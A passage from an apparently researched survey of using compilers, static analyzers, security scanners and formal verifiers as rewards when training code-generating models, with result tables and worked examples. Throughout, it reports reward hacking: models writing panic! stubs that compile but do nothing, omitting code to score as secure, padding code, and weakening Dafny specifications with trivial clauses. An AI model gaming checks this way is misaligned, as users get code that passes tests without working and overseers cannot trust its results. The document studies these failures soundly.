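The test results involve few problems, so they support only tentative conclusions. The percentages imply a test set of 194 problems, so CodeGen's drop from 4.54% to 3.62% amounts to about two problems. With 100 attempts per problem, training with the compile reward alone reduced the number of problems CodeGen solved from 22 to 18 and raised CodeT5's from 18 to 25. On a single attempt, CodeGen also did slightly better with ordinary Java training than with RLCF.

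CodeT5's gain under RLCF is harder to dismiss, and it probably came more from the discriminator than from the compiler. On a second set of problems, simple arithmetic in Java, almost every program already compiled before RLCF. RLCF still raised CodeT5's pass rate on these problems from 10.28% to 12.69%, which better compilation can't explain.

Newer training methods can still produce nonsense. In *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a model learned to write small web apps from rewards given by a compiler and ESLint, a JavaScript linter. The compile rate reached about 74%, but the apps showed a blank page. One app's code began plausibly, with a container and the heading "Crop Rotation Planner", but then became repeated, meaningless words. It didn't close its tags, so the build step was presumably too lenient. The problem disappeared once a language model also read the code and rewarded it for doing the task.

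### Rewarding each edit

Coding agents now work on existing projects and make many small changes, which leaves a single verdict at the end rather uninformative. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward for every step. It draws on compilers, type checkers and *language servers*, the background programs that underline errors in a code editor and find where a name is defined. The method, RLCSF, first gives the state of the project a score, called its potential:

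Φ = −w_D·D + w_S·S + w_A·A

D is the number of diagnostics (errors and warnings), S measures from 0 to 1 how safely the planned edit can be applied, A measures from 0 to 1 how confidently the tool has located the code in question, and the w's are weights. The reward for a step is

r = γΦ(after) − Φ(before) − w_E·E

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards and E is 1 if the tool itself reported an error, such as a conflicting edit.

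In Zhang's example, an agent renames a function. Diagnostics fall from 5 to 2, safety rises from 0 to 1 and confidence from 0.70 to 0.94. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and no discount, the reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. An edit that changes nothing and runs into a conflict gets −0.5.

With this construction, and without a discount or tool errors, the rewards for all the steps add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so an agent gains nothing by breaking code and then repairing it. It also cannot gain by running the checker on a smaller file, because changes in diagnostics count only if the checker covered the same code both times. But an agent can still remove diagnostics by deleting a faulty function, if nothing else refers to that function. Zhang therefore presents the reward as a supplement to a measure of task success. The proposal includes proofs about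 the reward but no training run, so whether it produces better agents is an open question.

### Five rewards side by side

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter diffusion models with each of five rewards in turn. Diffusion models start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. The static-checking reward is the Pylint score divided by ten, and code that doesn't parse gets no Pylint score. The table gives the results on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of contest problems. A problem counts as solved only if all three attempts pass every test.

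| Reward | What earns it | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Passing unit tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | Any non-empty code | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | Code that parses | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | A high Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
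| Similarity | Resemblance to a reference solution | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues found that DiffuCoder scored 13.2 points higher on HumanEval when trained with Pylint as the reward than with the test reward. They call static checking the most reliable of the rewards that don't run the code. But the comparison leaves out the models as they were before this training, so the gap could also mean that the test reward made DiffuCoder worse.

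Training on the format reward offers a rough substitute for the missing baseline. DiffuCoder soon earned that reward almost every time, which left little to learn from, so the training should have changed the model little. Compared with the format reward, the benefit of Pylint is much smaller and inconsistent. DiffuCoder scored 1.9 points higher with Pylint on HumanEval and 1.5 higher on LiveCodeBench, while Dream-Coder scored 2.6 higher on HumanEval but 4.1 lower on LiveCodeBench.

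Even this reading is uncertain. In the runs that combined several rewards, the syntax component also reached its ceiling early, yet DiffuCoder did far worse with the syntax reward than with the format reward. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that rewarding legality alone encourages legal but wrong code. It is just as possible that single runs differ by a dozen points by chance. All runs used the same random seed, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

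The best argument for the Pylint reward is that Pylint scores still differ on hard problems when every attempt fails its tests and so gets the same test reward. Some of those differences are only matters of style. Skipping the tests also saved time, though only 9.4% per batch of samples.

Combining the rewards didn't reliably help either. On LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder fell from 14.9 to 8.9 when the format reward was added to the test reward, whereas Dream-Coder rose from 3.6 to 11.1 with all five combined. During training, the total reward rose mostly from the components that are easy to earn, while the test reward stayed low.

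### When compile errors become rare

A compile reward teaches a model only to write valid syntax and, in languages whose compilers check for them, to use names that exist and types that match. These skills apply to every task and are worth teaching to a model that gets them wrong half the time. Teaching them becomes less valuable as the model improves, for two reasons that are easy to quantify.

Filtering out every program that fails to compile multiplies the share of correct programs on a task by at most one divided by the compile rate. Correct programs can therefore become two-thirds more common when the compile rate is 60%, but only 1% more common when it is 99%.

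The compiler reward also provides less training signal as more programs compile. A group in which every program compiles provides none, because all the rewards are equal. If each of ten samples compiles with a probability of 61%, as CodeGen's did, fewer than 1% of groups are like this. The share rises to 60% when the probability is 95%, and to 90% when it is 99%. When one program out of ten fails, GRPO gives it an advantage of −3 and each of the others +0.33, including any that are empty.

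Type checkers can extend the useful life of such a reward in a language like Python, where the compile step misses so much, although a model can satisfy many of them by declaring every value as "any". Other languages are strict from the start. Rust is the main example, and its compiler still catches current models out. This function, a shortened version of an example in Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, is meant to strip a header from a message and report whether it was marked urgent:

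```rust
fn strip_header(msg: &mut String) -> bool {
    let tag = &msg[..4];   // refers to the first four bytes
    msg.drain(..4);        // removes them
    tag == "HIGH"          // still needs them
}
```

Rust rejects the code because `tag` points into a message that the next line changes. Copying the header before removing it solves the problem. In a more permissive language, the same logic might compile and then compare the wrong bytes. The error is therefore a real bug related to memory safety, and penalizing it teaches the model more than syntax.

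Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used the compiler while models were writing code, rather than in training. Their tool takes a half-written program, fills the gaps with placeholders so that the ordinary Rust compiler can read it, and immediately passes any genuine error back to the model. They tested it with seven models, including frontier ones, on translating C projects to Rust and on writing code for recently changed libraries. Compared with feedback on finished files, it reduced compile errors further and produced more working code in most combinations of model and task. Even strong models therefore still made compile errors in 2026, and fixing them tended to go along with more working code. The experiment didn't test whether a Rust compile reward would teach models to avoid these errors in the first place.

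The placeholders also show the limits of such a reward. For the tool to work, they must compile wherever code is missing, whatever type of value belongs there. One of them is `panic!()`, which aborts a Rust program. A function containing only `panic!()` compiles whatever its return type, so it would earn the full reward.

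## Static security analyzers as rewards

A compile reward provides little training signal once nearly every program compiles. A security analyzer can still find faults in those programs, including ones that pass their unit tests, like the spliced query in the database example. Developers have to convert the analyzer's list of findings into a number to use it as a reward, and how they do this affects which programs the training reinforces.

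### From findings to a score

The simplest reward is 1 for a program with no findings and 0 for any other. Yao and colleagues use it in their method, REAL. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) does the same with Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru, but counts only findings of medium severity or higher. Other designs subtract either a fixed amount for each finding or an amount that depends on its severity. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) turns the findings of Bandit, the Python security scanner, into a score between 0 and 1.

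Suppose a model writes three programs for the database task. One is clean, one is safe but has three trivial findings, and one has a SQL injection and no other findings. The table compares three scoring rules, using invented deductions. The numbers in brackets are the GRPO advantages if the three programs form a group.

| Program | All or nothing | 0.2 off per finding | 0.7 off if serious, 0.1 if trivial |
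|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.07) | 1 (+1.16) |
| Three trivial findings | 0 (−0.71) | 0.4 (−1.34) | 0.7 (+0.12) |
| One SQL injection | 0 (−0.71) | 0.8 (+0.27) | 0.3 (−1.28) |

If the reward deducts a fixed amount per finding, a program with one serious injection flaw scores higher than one with three trivial flaws, so training reinforces the injection. An all-or-nothing rule avoids this but penalizes both programs equally. Weighting findings by severity ranks the programs sensibly, provided the analyzer's severity ratings are right.

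Deductions also favour short programs, since longer ones give the analyzer more to flag. Pylint's standard formula corrects for this by dividing the weighted findings by the number of statements. A program with 20 statements and one error scores 7.5 out of 10. Adding 20 statements that Pylint doesn't flag raises the score to 8.75, so the correction gives the model an incentive to pad its code.

All these rules give one number to the whole program, although a flaw is often confined to a line or two. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores individual tokens instead. A second language model sets a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws, and training spreads that penalty evenly over the program. Tokens that belong to a protective measure, such as a bounds check, receive a bonus. This method uses a language model to assess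 the code, but many static analyzers report line numbers and could provide similar detail.

### How REAL detects an injection

Consider a short program that builds its query in two steps:

```python
city = input("City: ")
query = "SELECT * FROM rooms"
if city:
    query = query + " WHERE city = '" + city + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The name `query` first refers to a harmless constant and later, perhaps, to text that contains user input. Whether `query` is dangerous therefore depends on the line. REAL's detector removes the ambiguity by converting the program to *static single assignment* form, in which every variable receives a value only once:

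```
city_1  = input("City: ")
query_1 = "SELECT * FROM rooms"
if city_1:
    query_2 = query_1 + " WHERE city = '" + city_1 + "'"
query_3 = query_2 if the branch ran, otherwise query_1
cursor.execute(query_3)
```

The detector marks `city_1` as a source because it holds user input, and the call to `cursor.execute` as a sink. It then searches for a path from the source to the sink. The constant `query_1` is harmless, but `query_2` contains `city_1`, and `query_3` may equal `query_2`. The input can therefore reach the database as part of the command without passing through a safeguard, so the program scores 0.

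Passing the city as a separate parameter, as in the parameterized query, would raise the score to 1. So would converting a numerical input, such as a price, from text to a number, which cannot carry a command. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned both repairs during training. It learned to use parameters while its query still had the wrong logic, with "and" where the task required "or". The security part of the reward reached its maximum before the unit-test part.

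The detector uses similar source-to-sink searches for most of the 18 types of flaw it covers, including command injection and path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside its folder). It considers the order of statements but doesn't distinguish between different calls to the same function. Suppose a program uses one helper to trim spaces from a name the user enters, which it only prints, and from a fixed table name, which it puts in a database query. The analysis merges the two calls and falsely reports that user input reaches the database.

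Yao and colleagues argue that this kind of over-reporting steers the model towards code that is easier to reason about, and that the analysis is precise enough for short, self-contained programs. This makes some sense, because a model can avoid a false alarm by writing the query more plainly, whereas code with a missed flaw gets the full reward.

For maintainability, REAL replaces the detector with MyPy and keeps the same all-or-nothing rule. MyPy reports both the temperature converter's arithmetic on text and its missing return annotation, and either error alone would reduce the score to 0. On APPS+, a set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 59.0% of the test tasks before REAL training, but only 15.8% of its programs satisfied MyPy. The model therefore had much to learn from the reward, although some of it was only to write annotations.

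### Speed and incomplete code

REAL's detector is small and built for short Python programs. General-purpose analyzers are harder to use during reinforcement learning, which needs verdicts on thousands of programs at every step. Wu and colleagues rejected them for their method, SecCoderX, for three reasons:

- Tools such as CodeQL run many rules on each program and are too slow.
- Many tools need code that compiles, especially for C and C++, but training tasks often ask for a single function that cannot compile alone.
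- Each tool covers a fixed set of flaws and languages, and misses the rest.

They instead trained a language model to do the job. This *reward model* takes a program and the name of one type of flaw, and outputs a verdict on whether the program has that flaw. They started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on about 37,000 programs with known labels and analyses written by GPT-4.1. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

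On average over four vulnerability-detection benchmarks, its precision was 59.37% and its recall 81.20%, so about four in ten of its alarms were false and it missed about one in five vulnerable programs. GPT-4.1 had similar precision (59.20%) and lower recall (75.94%). Wu and colleagues report that conventional analyzers were slower and less accurate on the same benchmarks.

These figures are good by the field's standards but poor for a reward. If half the benchmark programs are vulnerable, the reward model flags about 56% of the safe ones. It then rewards 44% of safe programs and 19% of vulnerable ones. Training still favours safe code on average, but the gap in expected reward is about 0.26, compared with 1 for a perfect check.

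Naming the flaw in advance improves detection. Without the name, precision falls to 53.97% and recall to 78.84%. SecCoderX can name the flaw because it builds each training task to provoke one type. However, a program that avoids that flaw but contains another can still earn the full security reward.

Better engineering can partly answer the objection about speed. Liu and colleagues also found CodeGuru unacceptably slow when they started it separately for every program, but most of the delay was startup time. They now pack many programs into one request, as if they were files in a single project, and analyze thousands in less than a minute. Batching doesn't help with tools that need compilable code, so the case for a reward model is stronger in C than in Python.

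### When almost every program is clean

Even a fast, accurate analyzer teaches nothing if it has nothing to report. Sijwali and Saha tested three open models on competition-style programming problems, mainly with Bandit as the security check:

| Model | Clean | Passes all tests | Valid Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.7% | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5% | 7.6% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 96.3% | 14.3% | 83.4% |

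StarCoder2 is the worst of the three models at programming but has the best security score. At least 79.5% of its programs counted as clean although they weren't valid Python. The tasks are also a poor test of security, because a program that reads a few numbers and prints another rarely has a reason to open a database or run a system command.

Suppose DeepSeek-6.7B writes eight programs for one of these tasks and all eight are clean. Each gets a reward of 1, so the group's mean is 1, and its standard deviation is 0. GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero, which software usually prevents by adding a tiny constant ε to the denominator:

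advantage = (1 − 1) / (0 + ε) = 0

All eight programs therefore contribute nothing to the update. At a pass rate of 14.3%, about one of the eight would solve the task on average, but the model doesn't learn from it. If training includes a KL penalty, only that penalty changes the model, pulling it back towards the reference model. PPO has the same problem once its value model learns to always predict a reward of 1.

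If each program independently has a 96.3% chance of being clean, 74% of groups of eight are entirely clean. The real share is probably higher, since flaws tend to cluster in the few tasks prone to them.

Sijwali and Saha then trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, with a reward weighted 60% for function and 40% for security. They evaluated each version on 20 tasks. Bandit flagged no issues in any of the programs, so the security term gave every program the same 0.4 points. A cruder count of suspicious text patterns rose in the version trained longest. Sijwali and Saha attribute this to longer and more varied programs, but it is hard to conclude more from 20 tasks.

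Saturation depends on the tasks as well as the model, so one remedy is to choose tasks that provoke flaws. Another is to fill more of each batch with informative tasks, meaning those whose programs earn different rewards. Liu and colleagues set the size of each batch using the share of informative tasks in the previous one. If they want 100 informative tasks and a quarter of the last batch was informative, they draw 400. Each update took 611 seconds with this method and 694 seconds with an established alternative, which draws repeatedly until it has enough informative tasks and discards any surplus.

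### When the reward is also the measure

Yao and colleagues report large security gains for REAL, but they measure those gains with the same detector that sets the reward. They built the detector partly because CodeQL worked badly on SecCodePLT+, one of their two security benchmarks, and they tailored it to the vulnerabilities in that benchmark. The security score would also rise if the model learned to write unsafe code that the detector misses.

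The problem affects their comparison of the detector with *safety unit tests*, which run a program on hostile inputs and check that the attack fails. They trained models of three sizes with each kind of security reward. The figures are percentages of test tasks, and "clean" means the detector found nothing.

| Size | Security reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
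|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Safety tests | 45.7 | 34.1 | 13.4 | 45.9 | 82.4 | 38.8 |
| | Detector | 58.5 | 79.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 89.4 | 69.4 |
| 3B | Safety tests | 65.2 | 46.3 | 24.4 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 74.1 |
| | Detector | 73.8 | 84.8 | 60.4 | 84.7 | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| 7B | Safety tests | 63.4 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 76.5 |
| | Detector | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 85.9 |

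The model trained on the detector's output scores best in every column, but the "clean" and "both" columns are biased in its favor because the other model was not trained on that output. A fair comparison would also score both models on the safety tests.

The "works" columns are better evidence because they come from functional unit tests. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model solved 20 more of the 164 tasks with the detector than with safety tests. On SafeSQL, a set of 85 database tasks, the difference was one task. So the detector was at least as compatible with working code as the safety tests, and sometimes much more so. It is still unclear whether the detector also produced safer code.

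*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such gains hold up under an independent check. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and re-ran some of the methods on the same models. The baseline sampled several programs and kept the top one in a ranking based partly on analyzer findings. With the same number of model calls, methods that trained the model beat this baseline only on issue counts from their own analyzers. In a separate comparison of 66 methods on one model, security methods lowered the number of findings far more often than they raised the joint rate.

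### PurpCode and the Amazon challenge

Liu and colleagues developed PurpCode for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2024–2025, in which five university teams trained coding assistants and five others tried to make them misbehave. PurpCode came first among the defending teams. It uses an analyzer at nearly every stage, to find training material, to filter examples, and then as a reward.

The team collected about 92,000 pieces of possibly vulnerable Python code and kept the 7,288 in which analyzers confirmed a flaw. Some came from a language model that had read the documentation of a security rule and then written code to break it. From the confirmed pieces, the same model produced about 69,000 requests likely to lead to similar flaws. Training then had two stages:

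1. In *rule learning*, the model studies worked answers that list the relevant security rules before giving the code. CodeGuru checks the code in these answers, and failures drop out.
2. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, CodeGuru scores the model's own answers to security-related requests. Separate tasks reward correct code, harmless answers to malicious requests, and useful answers to ordinary security questions.

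With a plain 0-or-1 reward, the model learned to get full marks by leaving out code, since an answer without code is always secure. Liu and colleagues therefore gave full marks only to answers that contain secure code, 0 to vulnerable code, and 0.8 to refusals without code, so that the model could still refuse malicious requests. On a security task, attempting the code then earns a higher expected reward than refusing only if the code has more than an 80% chance of being secure. The tasks that reward helpful answers have to offset this incentive to refuse, and they seem to have done so. On one benchmark of harmless requests that sound suspicious, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 84.4% before training and 92.7% after.

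An analyzer also doesn't take the user's request into account. One benchmark prompt asks for a function that uses SHA-1, an outdated method of computing digital fingerprints. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the function and CodeGuru flagged it, which Liu and colleagues count as a correct detection. Used as a reward, that flag would teach a model to disobey the request. Disobeying may be right for a password system, but not for a program that has to read old files.

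PurpCode's results depend heavily on what does the measuring. These are percentages for the 32B model:

| Benchmark | How it decides | Before | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| Attacks from the challenge | CodeGuru | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| CWEval (Python) | Tests of function and security | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |

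The first two benchmarks use CodeGuru, the same analyzer as in training. CodeLMSec uses a different one, so its large gain shows that the model did not just learn CodeGuru's quirks. Only CWEval requires the code to work. Its scores move in steps of four points, which implies 25 tasks, so the eight-point gain there is two tasks. In a 14B version, reinforcement learning raised the CodeLMSec score from 54.7% to 98.4% but left CWEval unchanged at 52%.

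The version that competed was even smaller, an 8B model that Amazon supplied to all the defenders. Liu and colleagues reported to the organisers that rule learning doubled its safety score against one tournament's attacks and that reinforcement learning multiplied it by a further 1.2. Most of the improvement therefore came before CodeGuru was used as a reward, although CodeGuru had already filtered the examples. The attacking teams were also trying to trigger the same kinds of check that the defenders trained on, so optimizing for CodeGuru's results was useful in itself.

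### Do the habits carry over?

An analyzer covers only some languages and flaws, so its value as a reward depends partly on whether the model becomes more careful elsewhere. PurpCode's security training focused on Python, but CyberSecEval includes other languages. The 32B model's share of secure programs rose in all of them:

| Language | Before | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
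|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 74.6% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Java | 48.5% | 53.3% | 83.0% |
| JavaScript | 55.8% | 59.4% | 74.7% |
| Rust | 62.7% | 66.7% | 77.9% |
| PHP | 61.7% | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| C++ | 75.7% | 74.1% | 85.7% |
| C | 56.4% | 58.1% | 66.1% |
| C# | 75.3% | 78.3% | 80.9% |

Java improved more than Python. Reinforcement learning contributed most of the gain in every language except C#, where the two stages contributed about equally. However, the benchmark does not test whether the programs work.

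Results are less favourable on tests that run the code. Quan and colleagues found that 25.0% of the 14B PurpCode model's C and C++ programs on CWEval were both correct and secure. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a smaller model that specialises in code, reached 28.9% without any security training. The two models have different starting points, so without a proper baseline we can't tell whether PurpCode's training helped in C.

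The clearest evidence of transfer to new types of flaw comes from *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), which uses no analyzer reward. *SecPI* has a strong model reason through the possible weaknesses of 1,327 ordinary programming tasks, then trains other models to imitate that reasoning without being prompted for it. Training the reasoning model QwQ-32B only on tasks that invite injection flaws raised its joint rate on memory-safety tasks by nine to ten points, and training it on memory safety raised its joint rate on injection tasks by 24.8 points. Python-only training also improved results in other languages, by 4.5 to 14 points for four models.

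This is much better transfer than SafeCoder achieved by training on pairs of flawed and repaired code. The difference may be because Wang and colleagues taught the models to consider what could go wrong, whereas SafeCoder taught them particular repairs. PurpCode's rule learning also trains the model to reason about weaknesses, so its gains in other languages may come as much from that reasoning as from CodeGuru's reward. Liu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning alone, because in early trials the untrained model could not produce good enough security reasoning to learn from.

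## Memory-safety and proof verifiers as rewards

It is harder to get unsafe code past a verifier than past a static analyzer, because a verifier has to prove that no execution within its limits violates the property being checked. Verifiers still accept an empty function, because it is trivial to prove safe.

### What a verifier checks without knowing the task

Some rules apply to almost every program, so a verifier can check them with no description of what the program is for:

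| Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Array bounds | Writing to the ninth element of an array that has eight |
| Valid pointers | Reading from a null pointer |
| Lifetimes | Using memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice |
| Arithmetic | Dividing by zero, or a sum too large for its type |
| No panics | A Rust program aborts because of an error |
| Termination | A loop never ends |

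CBMC, a widely used model checker for C, checks for memory-safety violations, overflow, division by zero and memory leaks, according to *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023). *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) lists similar built-in checks for ESBMC, a related tool. Kani runs similar checks on Rust code and also looks for panics.

Proving that a program terminates usually requires a deductive verifier, because a bounded model checker only checks executions up to a fixed length. Termination matters for a reward because a program that loops forever never returns a wrong answer, so it can satisfy a specification that only constrains the returned answer.

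Even a generic rule such as forbidding overflow has exceptions, and a reward that enforced it would penalize the many hash functions that overflow on purpose. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a language model choose the optional checks for each function, because turning them all on would hide real violations among spurious ones.

### Three verdicts on one function

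This C function copies a name into a buffer with room for eight characters and prints it:

```c
void show_name(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[8];
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = src[i];
    print_chars(buf, n);
}
```

If a bounded model checker unrolls the loop nine times, it finds a *counterexample*, n = 9, for which the last iteration writes past the end of `buf`. If it unrolls the loop only five times, it misses the bug and reports a *pass up to the bound*. If the function calls code that is too complex for the solver, the checker runs out of time and gives *no answer*.

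Adding `if (n > 8) return;` at the top fixes the function. The loop then never runs more than eight iterations, so a bound of nine covers every execution. CBMC can check whether a loop can run past the bound, which lets a developer give full reward to a complete proof and less to a partial one.

The verdict also depends on what the checker assumes about the rest of the program. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a loop that writes one element too many, but overruns its ten-element array only when there are ten records. A checker that assumes fewer than ten records misses the bug. Assuming too little can instead make the checker reject safe code. Sun and colleagues describe a helper function that reads four bytes from a given address. Checked alone, it fails because fewer than four bytes might be readable there, even though every caller ensures there are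 enough.

In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a language model translated programs into C for CBMC, and 7 of the 72 counterexamples were false, mostly because of wrong assumptions about the inputs. In a training reward, such false counterexamples would penalize safe code.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the name-printing task: the fixed function, the buggy one, a correct one that is too complex to check, and an empty one. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a counterexample, the GRPO advantages depend on what happens to the rest:

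| Answer | No answer scores 0 | No answer is left out | Empty passes are left out too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +1.00 | +0.71 | +1.00 |
| Buggy | −1.00 | −1.41 | −1.00 |
| Correct but too complex | −1.00 | left out | left out |
| Empty | +1.00 | +0.71 | left out |

Scoring code as 0 when the verifier returns no answer teaches the model to avoid complex code, including correct code. Excluding those samples from training instead lets the model avoid a penalty by writing code the verifier can't check.

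The last column uses an idea from Sun and colleagues, whose system treats a pass as inconclusive if the checker had no conditions to check. In a reward, this rule would catch the empty function but not a function that writes one valid byte and stops.

Other tools, such as sanitizers for C and C++ and Miri for Rust, avoid the problem of bounds by checking a program while it runs. They need test inputs and check only the paths those inputs take. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), sanitizers and ESBMC mostly flagged different C++ programs, with an overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward based on one kind of tool would therefore miss most of what the other finds.

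### Training runs that reward memory safety

Published training runs that reward a model for passing CBMC or ESBMC are hard to find. Sun et al. and Amusuo et al. both combine language models with a model checker, but neither trains a language model on the checker's verdicts, so their results don't show what a model would learn from such a reward.

The closest evidence comes from Rust, whose compiler includes a *borrow checker* that tracks which part of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long. With rare exceptions, code that compiles cannot make invalid memory accesses outside blocks marked `unsafe`. Rewarding a model for writing Rust code that compiles therefore also rewards it for writing memory-safe code.

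Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to translate C functions into Rust. One part of their reward is 1/(1 + number of compiler errors). The other measures function, using the share of unit tests passed or, where the code can't run on its own, resemblance to a reference translation. They trained the model with four different weightings and tested it on 145 functions from real projects:

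| Reward | Compiles | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Function only | 58.6% | 39.8% |
| Both, equal weight | 60.7% | 43.5% |
| Both, double weight on function | 60.8% | 40.8% |

With the compiler-only reward, almost every translation compiled, but none worked. Feng and colleagues found that the model had learned to write trivial code such as `panic!`, which aborts the program. In the same translation system, the original Qwen model produced working code for 28.3% of the functions.

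The training objective included a KL penalty, so in theory the share of working code should have risen along with the compile rate. Instead it fell to zero, which departs from the theory far more than the small losses in the RLCF experiments with Java.

Combining the rewards prevented the collapse. Equal weights also produced about five more working functions than the function reward alone, so the compiler reward may have helped a little, but such a small difference between single runs is weak evidence.

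Rewarding code that compiles and works doesn't necessarily make it safer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, also trained models to translate C into Rust. Their reward gives −1 to translations that don't compile or pass no tests, and otherwise the share of tests passed. A second model adds a score for the quality of the reasoning. Avoiding `unsafe` earns nothing directly. The table shows the share of translations with unsafe code before and after reinforcement learning, on 100 functions from the company Huawei and 107 from the Linux kernel:

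| Model | Huawei, before | Huawei, after | Linux, before | Linux, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 11.0% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 24.3% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 7.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 8.4% |

The rate fell in three cases and rose in three, and the averages barely changed. Luo and colleagues report that their method reduces unsafe code by about 13 points on both sets, but they averaged this over all their baselines, most of which only prompt the model. The improvement came from the supervised training before reinforcement learning. Neither set has tests, so it is unclear how many of these translations work.

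### Dafny: when the model writes the specification

Researchers have studied verifier rewards more thoroughly in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in deductive verifier. Dafny checks array bounds and termination by default. It also checks whatever the programmer writes down about the task, as in this specification for a search function:

```dafny
method FindFirst(items: seq<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
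  ensures 0 <= pos <= |items|
  ensures pos < |items| ==> items[pos] == key
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> items[j] != key
```

The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which must hold when the function returns. Here they require that the returned position is within the list or just past its end, that the item at that position is the key if the position is within the list, and that no earlier item matches. A specification can also have *preconditions*, which restrict the allowed inputs. For code with loops, Dafny usually also needs *invariants*, which are statements that are true before and after each iteration.

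In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for finished Dafny code. They first fine-tuned Qwen models of five sizes on 3,000 examples, then trained them with GRPO on another 4,500. The basic reward depends on whether the result is legal Dafny and whether the verifier can prove that the code meets the specification.

A weak specification is easier to prove than a strong one. For `FindFirst`, a model could keep only the first postcondition and still get full marks. Yan and colleagues therefore also measured how often the new specification was at least as strong as a reference version written by Claude, and in some runs they added a *subset reward* for this. It requires two implications:

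reference precondition ⇒ new precondition

reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

The new specification must accept every input the reference accepts and guarantee at least as much about the result. A postcondition that is always false would meet the second requirement, since a false statement implies anything, but no code that returns a result could satisfy that postcondition. The basic reward is therefore still necessary.

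The results on 512 test programs, in percent, were:

| Size | Verified: before | Basic reward | With subset reward | As strong as reference: before | Basic reward | With subset reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 | 92.8 | 65.8 | 18.0 | 20.7 | 30.1 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 22.1 | 27.0 | 40.4 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 27.9 | 30.7 | 49.8 |
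| 14B | 62.9 | 92.6 | 85.9 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 55.3 |

With the basic reward, the share of verified specifications rose by 30 to 59 points, but the share as strong as the reference rose by only 3 to 5 points. Yan and colleagues report that this second share kept falling during training. It still ended higher than it started, so it probably rose early and then lost part of the gain.

The change is clearer among the specifications that verified. Assuming every specification as strong as the reference also verified, specifications that strong fell from 54% of the smallest model's verified output before reinforcement learning to 22% after it.

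Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model dropping clauses it couldn't prove and adding trivial ones, such as 11 > 10. In one example, the code searches a grid for a princess, marked "p". The reference specification requires the returned position to contain a "p". The model trained with the basic reward wrote a specification that requires only that both coordinates lie between −1 and the edge of the grid. With the subset reward, the model's specification requires that the position contains a "p", or that it is (−1, −1) and the grid has no "p". This covers grids without a "p", which the reference excluded.

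The subset reward lowered the verification rate by 7 to 27 points compared with the basic reward, which is acceptable because many of the lost passes were probably of little value. It also almost eliminated trivial specifications. Of 115 failures that Yan and colleagues examined from a 3B model trained with it, only four had trivial specifications. Another 60 had specifications that were too weak in less obvious ways, and 51 were unprovable. But the subset reward requires a reference specification for every program, so it can't be used on arbitrary code.

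### When the specification is fixed but weak

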